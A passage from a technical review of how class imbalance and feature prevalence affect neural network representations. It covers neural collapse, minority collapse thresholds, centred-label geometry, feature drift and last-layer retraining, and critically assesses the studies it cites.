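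This is good evidence that learning order affects the final representation, because the experimenters changed the order directly. It is only indirect evidence about prevalence, because the prevalence experiment did not manipulate learning order, although the 2025 paper lists prevalence among the properties that bias representations by changing what a network learns first. A direct test would train a network on the rare attribute first, then add the common one, and compare the lengths of d.

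### Evidence that does not depend on the test data

Two other studies measured the effect of frequency in ways that avoid the factor p(1 − p). Both found that networks encode common features more strongly, although neither studied attributes that the network had learned perfectly.

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They showed each network an artificial image, changed its hue or the angle of its stripes very slightly, and measured how much the activations in each layer changed. This measures sensitivity at each hue or angle separately, so the result doesn't depend on how often that value occurs in the test images.

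Networks were more sensitive to hues that were more common in the training photographs. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue in the training set by 90 degrees and trained a new network, the pattern of sensitivity shifted too, so the frequencies probably caused it. The evidence is less clear for angles. Networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs, but networks trained on images rotated by 45 degrees kept some of that preference because it came partly from their architecture.

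Common features might also be more useful for the task. To rule this out, Benjamin and colleagues trained small networks to classify the angle of a striped pattern. The most common angles appeared about three times as often as the least common, but the researchers added more noise to the labels of common angles so that the whole dataset contained equal information about each label. The networks still became more sensitive to the common angles.

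Their explanation is that training stops before learning is complete. They show that a linear model that reconstructs images becomes sensitive to high-variance features first, and that the differences disappear only after infinite training time. This makes it harder to apply their result to the networks that learned all four attributes perfectly, since those trained for up to 500,000 passes, which gave the differences time to shrink.

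The other study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), measured something very close to d. It trained a simple model to compress a long list of features into a much smaller hidden layer and then recover the list. Some features were active far more often than others. Each feature has one vector in the hidden layer, and the model adds a multiple of that vector to the activations when the feature is active.

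With substantial weight decay, the vectors for the most frequent features had a length near 1, and most of the others stayed near 0. With little or no decay, the model represented many more features, but their vectors overlapped. When Liu and colleagues replaced the decay with a term that pulled every vector towards a length of 1, more frequent features were still more likely to exceed that length.

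So frequency can affect the length of a feature's vector as well as the variance it explains. But in this model, features compete for dimensions, with as many as 1,000 features sharing 10 to 100 dimensions in one set of runs. The networks in the prevalence experiment had 64 units in their last hidden layer and only four attributes to output, so the competition that shortens rare features' vectors may be weak or absent in them.

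### Weakly represented attributes still control the output

An attribute can explain little variance and still fully determine the network's answer. Its presence changes the output score by w · d, where w is the vector of weights from the last hidden layer to that output, so larger weights can make up for a shorter d.

Lampinen and colleagues flipped a network's answers by adding or subtracting multiples of d, and the results fit this account. The intervention worked on every test input, even for the hard attribute. The hard attribute needed a smaller change than the easy one, as expected if its two groups of activations lie closer together. They note that this might also make an attribute more vulnerable to disturbances.

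This experiment also varied difficulty and kept prevalence at 50%. Repeating it with a rare and a common attribute of equal difficulty would give another estimate of any learned difference between them. If d is equally long for both attributes, the pushes needed to flip the rare one back and forth should have about the same total size as those for the common one.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

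Lampinen and colleagues checked the gap between easy and hard attributes in many kinds of network. In simple networks like those in the prevalence experiment, the gap grew with depth and with smaller starting weights, while layer width made little difference. It appeared with every optimiser they tried, as long as they did not use dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Dropout changed the result for some optimisers. With stochastic gradient descent the easy attribute still explained more variance, but with Adam and a moderate dropout rate the hard attribute explained slightly more. This reversal appeared only at the end of training, after the network was already 90 to 95% accurate on the hard attribute. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, kept a fairly consistent bias when trained with dropout on sequences of letters. *Representation biases*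 says the biases generally persist under dropout, which is a little stronger than these results support.

Architecture can also change which attribute a network represents most strongly. On images of single objects that varied in colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks most strongly represented colour, the easiest attribute to learn. Residual networks, in which connections skip over some layers, represented shape most strongly even though they too learned colour first. When each image also contained two irrelevant objects and the task required only yes-or-no answers, the residual networks favoured colour and texture instead.

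Which attribute explains the most variance also depends on the layer. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the simplest attribute explained the most variance just before the output. The maximum nesting depth explained the most at the end of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the string.

All of these exceptions concern difficulty. The prevalence experiment used one simple architecture, one optimiser and two levels of prevalence, so it is unknown whether dropout or residual connections would also change the ranking of rare and common attributes. The experiment also gave each attribute its own output, so a higher score for one did not require a lower score for another. Classes in an ordinary classifier compete in this way, and Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* that theory predicts the lengths of their class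 means depend on class frequency.

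## The arrangement of classes in the last layer

When a classifier must choose one class for each input, the best position for each class in the last layer depends on the positions of all the others. On balanced data, training produces a very regular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, after training image classifiers well past zero training error, and named it neural collapse.

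In this state, all training examples of a class share a single point in the last layer's feature space. These points are equally far from their overall mean, and the lines from that mean to any two of them form the same angle, which is the largest that all pairs can share. Each class's classifier vector points in the direction from the overall mean to that class's point. The network then in effect assigns an input to the class with the nearest point.

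With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two classes is −1/(K − 1). Two classes point in opposite directions, three form the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four form the corners of a tetrahedron, about 109 degrees apart. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

Complete collapse would also erase every attribute that is not a label. If all pneumonia X-rays had identical last-layer features, no probe could use those features to identify which X-rays came from portable machines. Real networks come close to complete collapse but don't reach it, so some of that information can survive.

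### Treating the features as free variables

It is hard to prove that a deep network must end up like this, because all its layers interact. The layer-peeled model, from *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, keeps only the last layer. It treats the features of each training example as numbers to choose freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. The problem is then to choose the features h and the classifier vectors w that minimise

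(1/N) Σ loss(scores of example i, label of example i)

subject to two caps:

(1/K) Σ ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W

(1/K) Σ (average of ‖h‖² within class k) ≤ E_H

Here N is the number of training examples, the first sum runs over examples, and the other two run over classes. The score of class k is w_k · h, with no bias term. The loss is cross-entropy, which has no minimum without the caps.

The caps stand in for weight decay. The cap on the classifier vectors follows directly from it, but the cap on the features rests on the assumption that limiting the weights of the earlier layers has roughly the same effect as limiting the average squared length of the features. There is some indirect support for using the squared length. With three or more classes of the same size, every best solution of the model is an exact neural collapse, but this is no longer true if the cap sums any other power of the feature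 coordinates instead of their squares.

### Minority collapse

Suppose some classes have n_A examples each and the others have only n_B, and let R = n_A/n_B. In numerical solutions of the model, the angles between minority classifier vectors shrink as R grows. At a finite value of R, the angles reach zero and the vectors become identical. From that value on, the minority classes all get the same score on any given input. The network's scores may still indicate that an image belongs to a minority class, but not which one.

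This solution can be the best one available under the caps even though it makes training errors. For example, a dataset might have seven classes with 5,000 images each and three with five each. A network that treats the three small classes as one, but is otherwise perfect, misclassifies about 10 of the 35,015 training images, or 0.03%. Separating the small classes would take length away from the large ones, where it reduces the average loss more.

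To test the prediction, the researchers trained VGG13, a convolutional network, on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Seven classes kept all 5,000 of their training images, and the other three kept 5,000/R each. As R rose, the average cosine between the three minority vectors increased, reaching 1 near the predicted value of R. With weight decay ten times as strong, the vectors merged at a lower R. The researchers set the model's two caps from the trained networks, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

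Some of the collapses also occurred when the minority classes had almost no training data. ResNet18, a residual network, reached a cosine of 1 on the same seven-to-three split at R = 5,000, where each minority class has one image. Another experiment kept five images in each minority class and increased each majority class from five images to 5,000. Accuracy on new minority images fell, but this is weak evidence of collapse because the networks assigned many of these images to majority classes, which can happen without the minority classes merging.

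### Where the threshold lies

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* proves only that the minority vectors converge as R goes to infinity. An exact finite threshold came from Hong and Ling (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*. They replaced the caps with penalties, adding (λ_W/2)‖w‖² to the average loss for each classifier vector and (λ_H/2)‖h‖² for the features of each example. If λ is the square root of λ_W λ_H, the minority classes merge when

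Nλ > √n_B

The classifier vectors of the minority classes then coincide, and so do their feature means. In the inequality, √n_B is the strength with which the examples of two minority classes push those classes apart, and Nλ is the strength with which the penalty opposes this. Weight decay produces the same kind of cutoff in a two-layer linear network.

N appears in the threshold because the loss is an average over all examples, so every extra majority image dilutes the minority's contribution. For a fixed penalty and a fixed number of minority images, the classes merge once

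R ≥ (1/K_A) × (1/(λ√n_B) − K_B)

where K_A and K_B are the numbers of majority and minority classes. With λ = 0.005, 100 images in each minority class and five classes of each kind, the threshold is R = 3. A ratio that low would be harmless in most training, so this penalty is a strong one.

Hong and Ling tested these settings with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the minority classes merged at about 300 images per majority class, as predicted. They then fixed the class sizes at 500 and 100 and varied the penalty. The minority classes merged at λ = 0.0033, again as predicted. The theory was less accurate for the penalty at which all ten classes merge into one. The predicted value was about 0.0075, but the network had already reached that state at 0.0069.

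Unusually, these networks were trained with a penalty directly on their last-layer features and no weight decay. Ordinary training has no setting that corresponds to λ_H, so practitioners can't use the formula to calculate a safe imbalance ratio from their weight decay.

Many networks apply a function called ReLU to their last-layer features, which replaces negative values with zero. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model*, solved the problem for features that can't be negative. The class means are then at right angles to one another, whatever the label proportions, and only their lengths differ. A class with n_k examples collapses when

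n_k ≤ (K/(K − 1)) × N² λ_W λ_H

For ten classes, this threshold is 11% higher than the one for unrestricted features. It applies to each class separately, so it also covers datasets whose class sizes decline gradually.

At the threshold, the mean of the class has shrunk to zero. For ten classes in one dataset, the formula that Dang and colleagues derive gives the longest mean to a class with about three times the threshold number of examples. Means are shorter for larger classes and for smaller classes nearer the threshold, so a short mean can belong either to a very common class or to one barely above the threshold.

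Their experiments support the predicted arrangement but do not test the collapse. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 subsets with 100 to 500 images per class, and the features and classifier vectors moved close to the predicted pattern. With the penalties they used, the threshold for collapse was about 0.01 images per class, far below the size of any class in the experiments.

### Even scores from uneven vectors

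Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, studied networks that classify every training example correctly, which rules out minority collapse. They treated the features as free variables, with a penalty close to zero. The vectors then grow without limit, but their directions settle. To find those directions, the researchers looked for the classifier vectors and features with the smallest total squared length for which the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example.

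With K classes, the correct class always scores 1 − 1/K in the solution, and every other class scores −1/K. These scores are the one-and-zero labels with 1/K subtracted from each. They form what may be called the centred label matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each example. The scores are the same for common and rare classes at every imbalance ratio. Label proportions affect only how much the classifier vector and the feature vector each contribute to a score.

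A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent patterns and gives the strength of each, shows how. Take four classes, of which classes 1 and 2 have R times as many examples as classes 3 and 4. The centred label matrix then contains three contrasts between classes, with these strengths (in units of √n_B):

| Contrast | Strength σ |
|---|---|
| Class 1 against class 2 (both large) | √R |
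| The large classes against the small ones | √((R + 1)/2) |
| Class 3 against class 4 (both small) | 1 |

The classifier vectors contain each contrast multiplied by √σ, and the features contain it divided by √σ, so the two factors cancel in the scores. This scaling keeps the total length of the vectors down, because a class has only one classifier vector but a feature vector for every example. For a large class, a longer classifier vector and shorter features give a smaller total.

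### Four classes, two of them large

At R = 10, the strengths are 3.16, 2.35 and 1. Using one coordinate for each contrast, the vectors of the two small classes are

w₃ = (0, −0.77, 0.71) and w₄ = (0, −0.77, −0.71)

h₃ = (0, −0.33, 0.71) and h₄ = (0, −0.33, −0.71)

At R = 1, the middle coordinate is −0.5 in all four vectors, and each pair is 109 degrees apart. At R = 10, the part that the two classifier vectors have in common has grown, so the angle between them is down to 85 degrees. The common part of the features has shrunk, so the angle between them has widened to 130 degrees. The same calculation gives the other values:

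| | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between minority classifier vectors | 109° | 85° | 56° |
| Angle between majority classifier vectors | 109° | 117° | 118° |
| Angle between minority feature means | 109° | 130° | 150° |
| Angle between majority feature means | 109° | 101° | 100° |
| Length of classifier vectors, majority ÷ minority | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Length of feature means, minority ÷ majority | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
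| Angle between a minority class's classifier vector and its own feature mean | 0° | 22° | 47° |

Imbalance pushes the rare classes' classifier vectors together but drives their features apart, so researchers who looked at only one of the two would reach opposite conclusions. The rare classes are no harder to tell apart on the training data, because the correct score still exceeds the other by exactly 1. As R grows, the angle between w₃ and w₄ changes, but the distance between their tips stays the same.

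Minority collapse also occurs here, but only in the limit as R goes to infinity. The angle between the minority classifier vectors approaches zero slowly, and by the same formula it falls to 10 degrees only when R is about 137,000.

With two classes there is only one contrast, so the two classifier vectors point in opposite directions and have equal lengths at any R, as do the two feature means. The pneumonia network's 99 to 1 ratio would not change this part of its geometry. Results about minority classes merging or spreading apart apply only when there are at least three classes, and usually only when two or more of them are rare.

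Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared these predictions with ResNet18 and VGG13 networks trained on three image datasets, with five large classes and five small ones. At ratios up to 100, the networks moved closer to the centred-label geometry during training and ended closer to it than to the even arrangement. The fit was better for classifier vectors than for features, and better for lengths than for angles. It was worst at R = 100, where the networks were still some distance from this geometry after 350 passes through the data.

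Slow learning probably explains part of that gap. When the researchers trained the free-feature model by stochastic gradient descent, it also approached the solution slowly, and more slowly at higher ratios. They also note that nobody has proved that gradient descent must reach the best solution for imbalanced data with more than two classes.

### How regularisation connects the two accounts

In one account, rare classes merge at a finite imbalance ratio, while in the other they stay separable at every ratio. The difference comes mostly from the strength of the penalty relative to the pull of the rarest classes, Nλ/√n_B in the notation above. When this quantity is 1 or more, the minority classes merge. As it approaches zero, the solution approaches the centred-label geometry.

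Real training falls somewhere in between. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that with more than two classes and imbalanced data, no positive penalty produces exactly the centred-label geometry. On balanced data, the arrangement is even at every penalty strength that doesn't erase the differences between classes. Anyone interpreting the angles between classes therefore needs to know that changing the weight decay can change them when the data is imbalanced, but should not when it is balanced.

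The experiments are consistent with this account. Both research groups trained VGG13 for 350 passes with the same weight decay, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested ratios only up to R = 100. At that ratio, each minority class had 50 images, and their networks still fitted all the training data. The clearest collapses occurred at much higher ratios or with stronger weight decay.

The arrangement also depends on how a model limits the size of features. Thrampoulidis and colleagues penalise the features of every example, so large classes add more to the penalty. The layer-peeled model averages within each class first, so a class of 5,000 counts no more than a class of 50. If its caps become very loose while R stays fixed, the loss depends almost entirely on the smallest margin between scores, class sizes no longer matter, and the best solution is the even arrangement. The networks that Thrampoulidis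 and colleagues measured were closer to the uneven one, which suggests that penalising every example's features approximates ordinary training better.

Hong and Ling prove that the average scores of the classes approach the even pattern, despite the imbalance, as the dataset grows with R and Nλ held fixed. Growing the dataset this way weakens the penalty relative to the minority's pull. They also state that the classifier vectors and feature means approach the even pattern, but this does not follow from their formula for those vectors. If the scores are even and the class sizes are not, the formula gives the centred-label geometry, with its unequal lengths and angles. Their experiment, at R = 2, measured only the scores.

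### A nearly even arrangement at 100 to 1

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, reported nearly perfect neural collapse in a ResNet18 trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which class sizes decline from the most common class to the rarest, with an imbalance ratio of 100. The cosine between a class's feature mean and the classifier vectors of other classes averaged −0.109, and the even arrangement would give −0.111. The average for a small vision transformer was −0.111. Features from the same class were almost identical in both networks.

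This is consistent with the earlier results, because the training removed label proportions from the problem. Class sizes enter a free-feature model in two places, the loss and the penalty on the features. Li and colleagues averaged the loss within each class before averaging over classes, which gives an image from the rarest class 100 times the weight of one from the most common class. They also fixed the length of every feature vector and every classifier vector at 1, so longer classifier vectors could not compensate for shorter features. Once the features of each class have shrunk to a point, the problem is identical to the balanced one, and they prove that the even arrangement is the best solution for any class sizes.

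They trained without weight decay for 800 passes, more than twice the 350 that Thrampoulidis and colleagues used. Long training probably helped the networks get so close to the ideal, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the even arrangement. In the same paper, networks trained with an ordinary average over all images became more uneven as the ratio rose.

In one such network, trained with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, the angles between classes ranged from about 107° (cosine −0.3) for the most common classes to about 84° (cosine 0.1) for the rarest. In the even arrangement, every angle is 96°. With the re-weighted loss, all the cosines fell within a range of 0.024. This network used a binary version of cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it is not a direct test of the theories above.

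With vectors fixed at unit length, the feature means of rare classes were closer together than those of common classes, whereas in the centred-label geometry they are further apart. The fixed length is one likely reason. In the centred-label geometry, features and classifier vectors deform in opposite ways because one can grow while the other shrinks, but unit vectors cannot change length.

Hong and Ling report that ordinary networks trained without weight decay showed neither minority collapse nor the regular arrangement of class means. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the fixed lengths limit the size of the scores in place of weight decay.

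Li and colleagues also tested the extreme case of an infinite ratio, where some classes have no training images at all. They trained a vision transformer on 50 of the 100 classes in a similar dataset but gave it classifier vectors for all 100. By the fiftieth pass, the 50 unused vectors were practically identical, because every image pushes them all away in the same manner and none pulls any of them towards a direction of its own. Rare classes in ordinary training are in a milder version of this situation, since a few images pull their vectors apart while a great many push them the same way.

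### What free-feature models leave out

These models have no inputs and their classes differ only in size, so a rare class of cats is as far from a common class of dogs as from an equally common class of ships. In a real network, similar images tend to produce similar features, so two rare classes may be close because they look alike. Experiments on small tabular datasets also found that imbalance does little harm when classes are easy to separate. The models can't explain this result because all their classes are equally easy to separate.

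These models also have no earlier layers. They assume that a network can produce any features it needs, which leaves out the stage at which rare classes are hardest to learn. Hong and Ling measured how far trained networks were from the model's solution. The average scores differed from the prediction by about 4% for a VGG13 with class sizes between 3,000 and 5,000, and by about 10% for a VGG11 with class sizes between 1,000 and 5,000. They suggest that the greater imbalance may explain the larger difference, although the networks were different too.

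Most of the theorems assume that the last layer has about as many dimensions as there are classes, or more. Image classifiers usually satisfy this, but a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of words often does not. Dang and colleagues leave the case with too few dimensions as an open problem.

Test data is the largest omission, since the theorems and most of the measurements describe only the features of training examples. Hong and Ling cite experiments by Hui and colleagues on three standard image datasets, where the features of training images collapsed but those of test images did not. A network can place the features of all 50 training images of a rare class at one point, at an ideal angle to every other class, and still scatter those of new images from that class among neighbouring classes.

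## What networks learn about rare classes, and whether retraining the last layer recovers it

*Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* examines last-layer features to find out why networks that fit their training images still misclassify so many new images of rare classes. The researchers trained ResNet-32, a small residual network, on two versions of CIFAR-10. One had 5,000 images in each of the ten classes. In the other, class size shrank by a constant factor from each class to the next, from 5,000 images down to 50. The test set had 1,000 images per class.

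The network trained on the imbalanced version correctly classified 98% of the training images in its largest class and 96% in its smallest. On test images, it classified 94% and 62% correctly. When a network of the same design was trained on photographs of house numbers, again with an imbalance ratio of 100, its accuracy in the rarest class fell from 100% on training images to 61% on test images.

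### Splitting a score into contributions

ResNet-32 computes 64 last-layer features for each image. Apart from the bias, a class's score is the sum of each feature's contribution, which is the feature multiplied by its weight for that class. The researchers ranked the contributions to the predicted class and counted how many of the largest were needed to exceed the next-highest class score. For example, if an image's two largest contributions to "truck" are 8 and 5, and the next-highest class score is 11, two features are enough.

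Two features were enough for over 90% of the training images in the four rarest classes, which had about 50 to 230 images each. Two were often too few in the four most common classes, but seven were enough for more than 94% of the images in every class. The rare classes needed fewer features because each feature contributed more. The largest contribution averaged 8.3 in the four rarest classes and 2.6 in the six most common. In the network trained on balanced data, the largest contribution ranged only from 1.5 to 3.4.

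A large contribution can come from a large weight or a large feature value. In the two rarest classes, the top contributions were above 8 but the corresponding weights were only about 1.2, so the feature values must have been close to 7. The ten largest weights added up to 4.5 for the rarest class and 7.5 for the most common one. The free-feature models also predict smaller weights and larger features for rare classes.

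A network can have smaller features and larger weights and still make the same predictions. The fact that the weights are much smaller than the contributions therefore doesn't support the study's inference that rebalancing the weights may achieve little.

The choice of classes may explain some of the concentration on a few features. The four rarest classes were always frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Even in the balanced network, three features were sufficient more often for these four classes than for the other six, so they may be easier to recognise from a few cues. But the balanced network showed no clear trend when the researchers allowed only two features, and none of its features supplied more than 26% of a class's score on average. In the imbalanced network, five classes had a feature that supplied more than 35%. Imbalance therefore probably concentrates the scores, though by less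 than a comparison of rare and common classes within one network suggests.

### Why a few strong features are fragile

Suppose a truck's score of 16 comes from two features that contribute 8 each. If a new truck lacks one of them, perhaps because something hides its wheels, it loses half its score. If the 16 came from eight features that contribute 2 each, losing one would lower the score by an eighth.

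Small samples make this kind of reliance likely. A few patterns may appear in almost all of 50 truck images, and a network that responds strongly to those patterns gains little on its training set by learning others. In the two rarest classes, four or five features were among the strongest in over 90% of training images, while in the most common class no feature was among the strongest in more than 67%. The researchers suggest that the variety of a class's examples matters as much as their number.

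They then compared feature values in training and test images. For test images that the network classified correctly, average values were close to those in training, with an overall difference of 2.36. For the images the study calls false positives, the difference was 12.42, and many of the rare classes' strongest features had only about half their training values. About 70% of the most frequent features were the same as in training, so the network was mostly using the same features at lower strength.

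It is hard to tell what this comparison shows about missed trucks. A false positive for "truck" is normally an image of something else that the network classifies as a truck, and such an image would be expected to have weaker truck features. The study's explanation assumes these images belong to rare classes and that the network misclassified them as common ones. If that assumption is wrong, the halved values are not direct evidence about why the network misses rare classes.

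### Drift towards similar classes

Having more features protects a class only if they don't all weaken together. In *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning*, Hou, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe one way this can happen, which they call feature drift. The test features of a rare class tend to move away from its training features and towards those of common classes that look similar. One class can drift in several directions. In their example, one test photograph of a Chesapeake Bay retriever, a rare class, drifts towards golden retrievers and another towards flat-coated retrievers.

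Hou and colleagues attribute drift to memorisation, in which the network learns details of the few training images that new images don't share. *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Ye, Zhan and Chao, 2021) traces drift to an earlier stage of training. Networks first assign most minority images to majority classes, as in the minority initial drop, and must then push those images' features across the class boundary to correct the errors. This could produce drift because training pushes only the features of the training images, so a new image of a retriever might stay near where the network first put all retrievers.

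Measurements of the gap between training and test features need a baseline, because some of it would appear without any drift. Hou and colleagues measured the distance between a class's average training features and its average test features, and found that it grows as the number of training images falls. But an average over a few images is also less precise. If training and test features came from exactly the same distribution, with variance σ² in each feature, the expected squared distance per feature would be

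σ² (1/n + 1/m)

for n training images and m test images. With 1,000 test images, this is about 17 times as large for a class with 50 training images as for one with 5,000, which makes the typical distance about four times as long.

Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, used a measure that depends more strongly on the number of training images. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each feature in a class's training images, then measured how far the test images went beyond that range. The gap was wider for minority classes and generally increased with the level of imbalance. However, even if the training and test values came from the same distribution, a class with 50 training images and 1,000 test images would have a 95% chance of having its highest value in the test set. With 5,000 training images, the chance is 17%. Researchers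 could measure this effect by drawing 50 test images at random and comparing them with the remaining 950.

The direction of drift is more informative than its size, because sampling error would scatter the averages in all directions rather than move them toward similar common classes. Hou and colleagues show the direction mainly with a two-dimensional map made by t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but can distort longer distances, so the evidence for the direction is suggestive.

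### How much a new last layer recovers

A better final layer should find the trucks that the network misses, unless the features lack the necessary information, in which case no final layer can. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* includes a test of this. The researchers froze all the layers below the last one in the network trained on imbalanced data, passed the full balanced training set through them, and trained a new last layer on the resulting features.

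The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies easily, and LDAM uses a wider margin for rarer classes. The last column shows the share of the lost accuracy that retraining the last layer recovered.

| Dataset and loss | Balanced data | Imbalanced data | Imbalanced data, new last layer | Loss recovered |
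|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.65% | 72.56% | 78.60% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 92.65%* | 70.20% | 80.44% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, LDAM | 92.65%* | 77.80% | 80.30% | 17% |
| House numbers, cross-entropy | 94.91% | 83.29% | 85.60% | 20% |
| Faces, cross-entropy | 96.90% | 87.65% | 92.70% | 55% |

*These rows use the cross-entropy result for balanced data.

On CIFAR-10, the three networks trained on imbalanced data were up to 7.6 points apart before the last layer was retrained and within 2 points of one another afterwards. All three remained at least 12 points below the network trained on balanced data. The new last layer was trained on 5,000 images of every class, so a shortage of rare-class images at this stage can't explain the remaining errors. This is good evidence that the frozen features lacked information about the classes, at least in a form that a linear layer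 could use.

Comparing the networks trained on the imbalanced and balanced sets gives weaker evidence that label proportions caused the deficit, because the sets also differed in size. The imbalanced set, in which each class was smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, had about 12,400 images, while the balanced set had 50,000. Even with equal classes, a network trained on a quarter of the data would learn worse features. A better comparison would be a network trained on about 1,240 images of each class, which would match the total size of the imbalanced set.

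The test may also understate what the features contain. The frozen layers had already trained on all 5,000 images of the most common class, but on only 50 of the rarest. Features usually cluster more tightly for images a network has trained on than for new ones. The new last layer may therefore have learned boundaries too close to the common classes and misclassified some of their test images. Training the last layer only on images that the frozen layers had not trained on would avoid this.

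### Good features and a poor last layer?

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that "data imbalance might not be an issue" for learning good features. They used ImageNet-LT, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each. They trained a network in the ordinary way for 90 passes through the data, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer for 10 passes, this time sampling every class equally often but adding no new images.

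| Accuracy on a balanced test set | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| New last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Whole network retrained with equal sampling | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on the rarest classes more than tripled without any change to the features, so the original network already contained useful information about these classes that its predictions did not reflect.

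Even an ideal network would do badly on a test set in which all classes are equally common, because its scores include the logarithm of each label's proportion in the training data. This gives a class with 1,280 training images a 5.5-point advantage over one with five, which is wrong for such a test set. Some of the improvement from any balanced last layer comes from removing this advantage, so the improvement does not mean the original last layer had failed to use the information about rare classes.

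Kang and colleagues also tried a much smaller correction, which indicates what else was wrong with the last layer. In the original network, common classes had longer classifier vectors. The correction divides each vector by a power of its own length:

new w_y = w_y / ‖w_y‖^τ

Rescaling the classifier vectors with a τ between 0 and 1 shortens the longest ones the most without changing their directions. This reached 49.4% accuracy over all classes, almost the same as the new last layer. So the original vectors already pointed in useful directions, and the network missed rare classes mainly because their scores were too small. The rescaling works only if common classes have longer vectors, which is not always true of networks trained with Adam.

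The improvements in the two studies are similar, at 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and 5.1 points on ImageNet-LT. The studies differ mainly in what they compared. The CIFAR-10 experiment found that its features were worse than those of a network trained on a larger, balanced dataset. Kang and colleagues compared features learned from the same imbalanced images under different sampling schemes. Ordinary sampling, which uses each image equally often, gave the best features for a new last layer. Sampling the classes equally therefore did not improve the features, but the study did not test whether balanced data would.

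The results are compatible with the network having learned much poorer features for rare classes. After retraining, accuracy was still 34 points lower on classes with fewer than 20 training images than on those with more than 100. The new last layer also had fewer than 20 images of each of these rare classes to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from poor features and how much from a poorly fitted last layer.

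Drift is one reason a retrained last layer can fit a rare class poorly. Hou and colleagues object that the last layer learns where the frozen layers place the training images of a rare class, while new images of that class land elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 experiment largely avoids this problem for its rarest class, because the frozen layers had not been trained on 4,950 of the 5,000 images used for retraining. Hou and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer with equal sampling lowers accuracy on common classes, even on their training images, which they call underfitting. But removing the common classes' advantage would lower their accuracy even if the fit were perfect.

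Dablain and colleagues tried to correct for drift without new images or new features. They created artificial examples of rare classes by mixing the features of a rare image with those of its nearest neighbour from another class, which extends the rare class towards its neighbours. They trained the last layer on the enlarged set and reported higher accuracy than leading resampling and cost-sensitive methods. If the improvement comes from anticipating drift, some errors on rare classes are due to a badly placed boundary, even where the features contain enough information to separate the classes.

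### Three training cells

The most extreme case comes from *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, in which Dong and Zhong (2026) trained three large models to identify cell types from gene activity. Each model had already learned general patterns from other collections of cells. In a multiple sclerosis dataset with 18 cell types, two types had only three training cells each: phagocytes, which engulf debris, and a diseased subtype of oligodendrocyte, the cell that insulates nerve fibres.

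The models almost always failed on these two types. Dong and Zhong tried six loss functions and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of a type's cells that a model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that type. Even with the best loss function, F1 for each type averaged less than 0.2 over the three models. The errors resembled drift, in that two related cell types accounted for 91 to 97% of the mistakes on phagocytes in every model.

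Linear probes on the frozen features had F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.47 for the two rare cell types, higher than the best result from the model's own last layer in all six combinations of model and cell type. The probes found most of the rare cells but also produced many false positives. Dong and Zhong conclude that the features still contain useful information that the loss functions leave partly unused.

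The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Dong and Zhong trained and tested the probes on different parts of the test set, which contained 34 cells of the oligodendrocyte subtype and 82 phagocytes. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from about 27 labelled cells of the subtype or 66 labelled phagocytes, while the model's last layer had only three labelled cells of the rare type. The probe results therefore show that a linear layer could find these cells with many more labels, but not that a better loss function could have found them with three.

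The probes also had an easier task, because they could learn from other cells of the same patients they were tested on, whereas the models had to identify cells from patients who were not in the training set. For microglia, a rare type that the models could learn with a suitable loss, the probe was slightly better than the last layer in one model and worse in two. We would expect this if the probes' advantage came mostly from additional labels.

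Dong and Zhong also trained two simpler methods directly on the gene measurements: a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Both scored zero on the two rarest types. Three cells were probably too few for any of these methods to learn from.

The features that distinguish phagocytes may come entirely from the models' earlier training on other cells, rather than from the imbalanced multiple sclerosis data. The result is therefore compatible with the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the network was trained from scratch and had to learn every feature from the imbalanced images. A fair test of the loss functions would fit the probe to the same three training cells, and testing the effect of the imbalanced training would also require probing the models before that training.

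### Keeping the number of rare examples fixed

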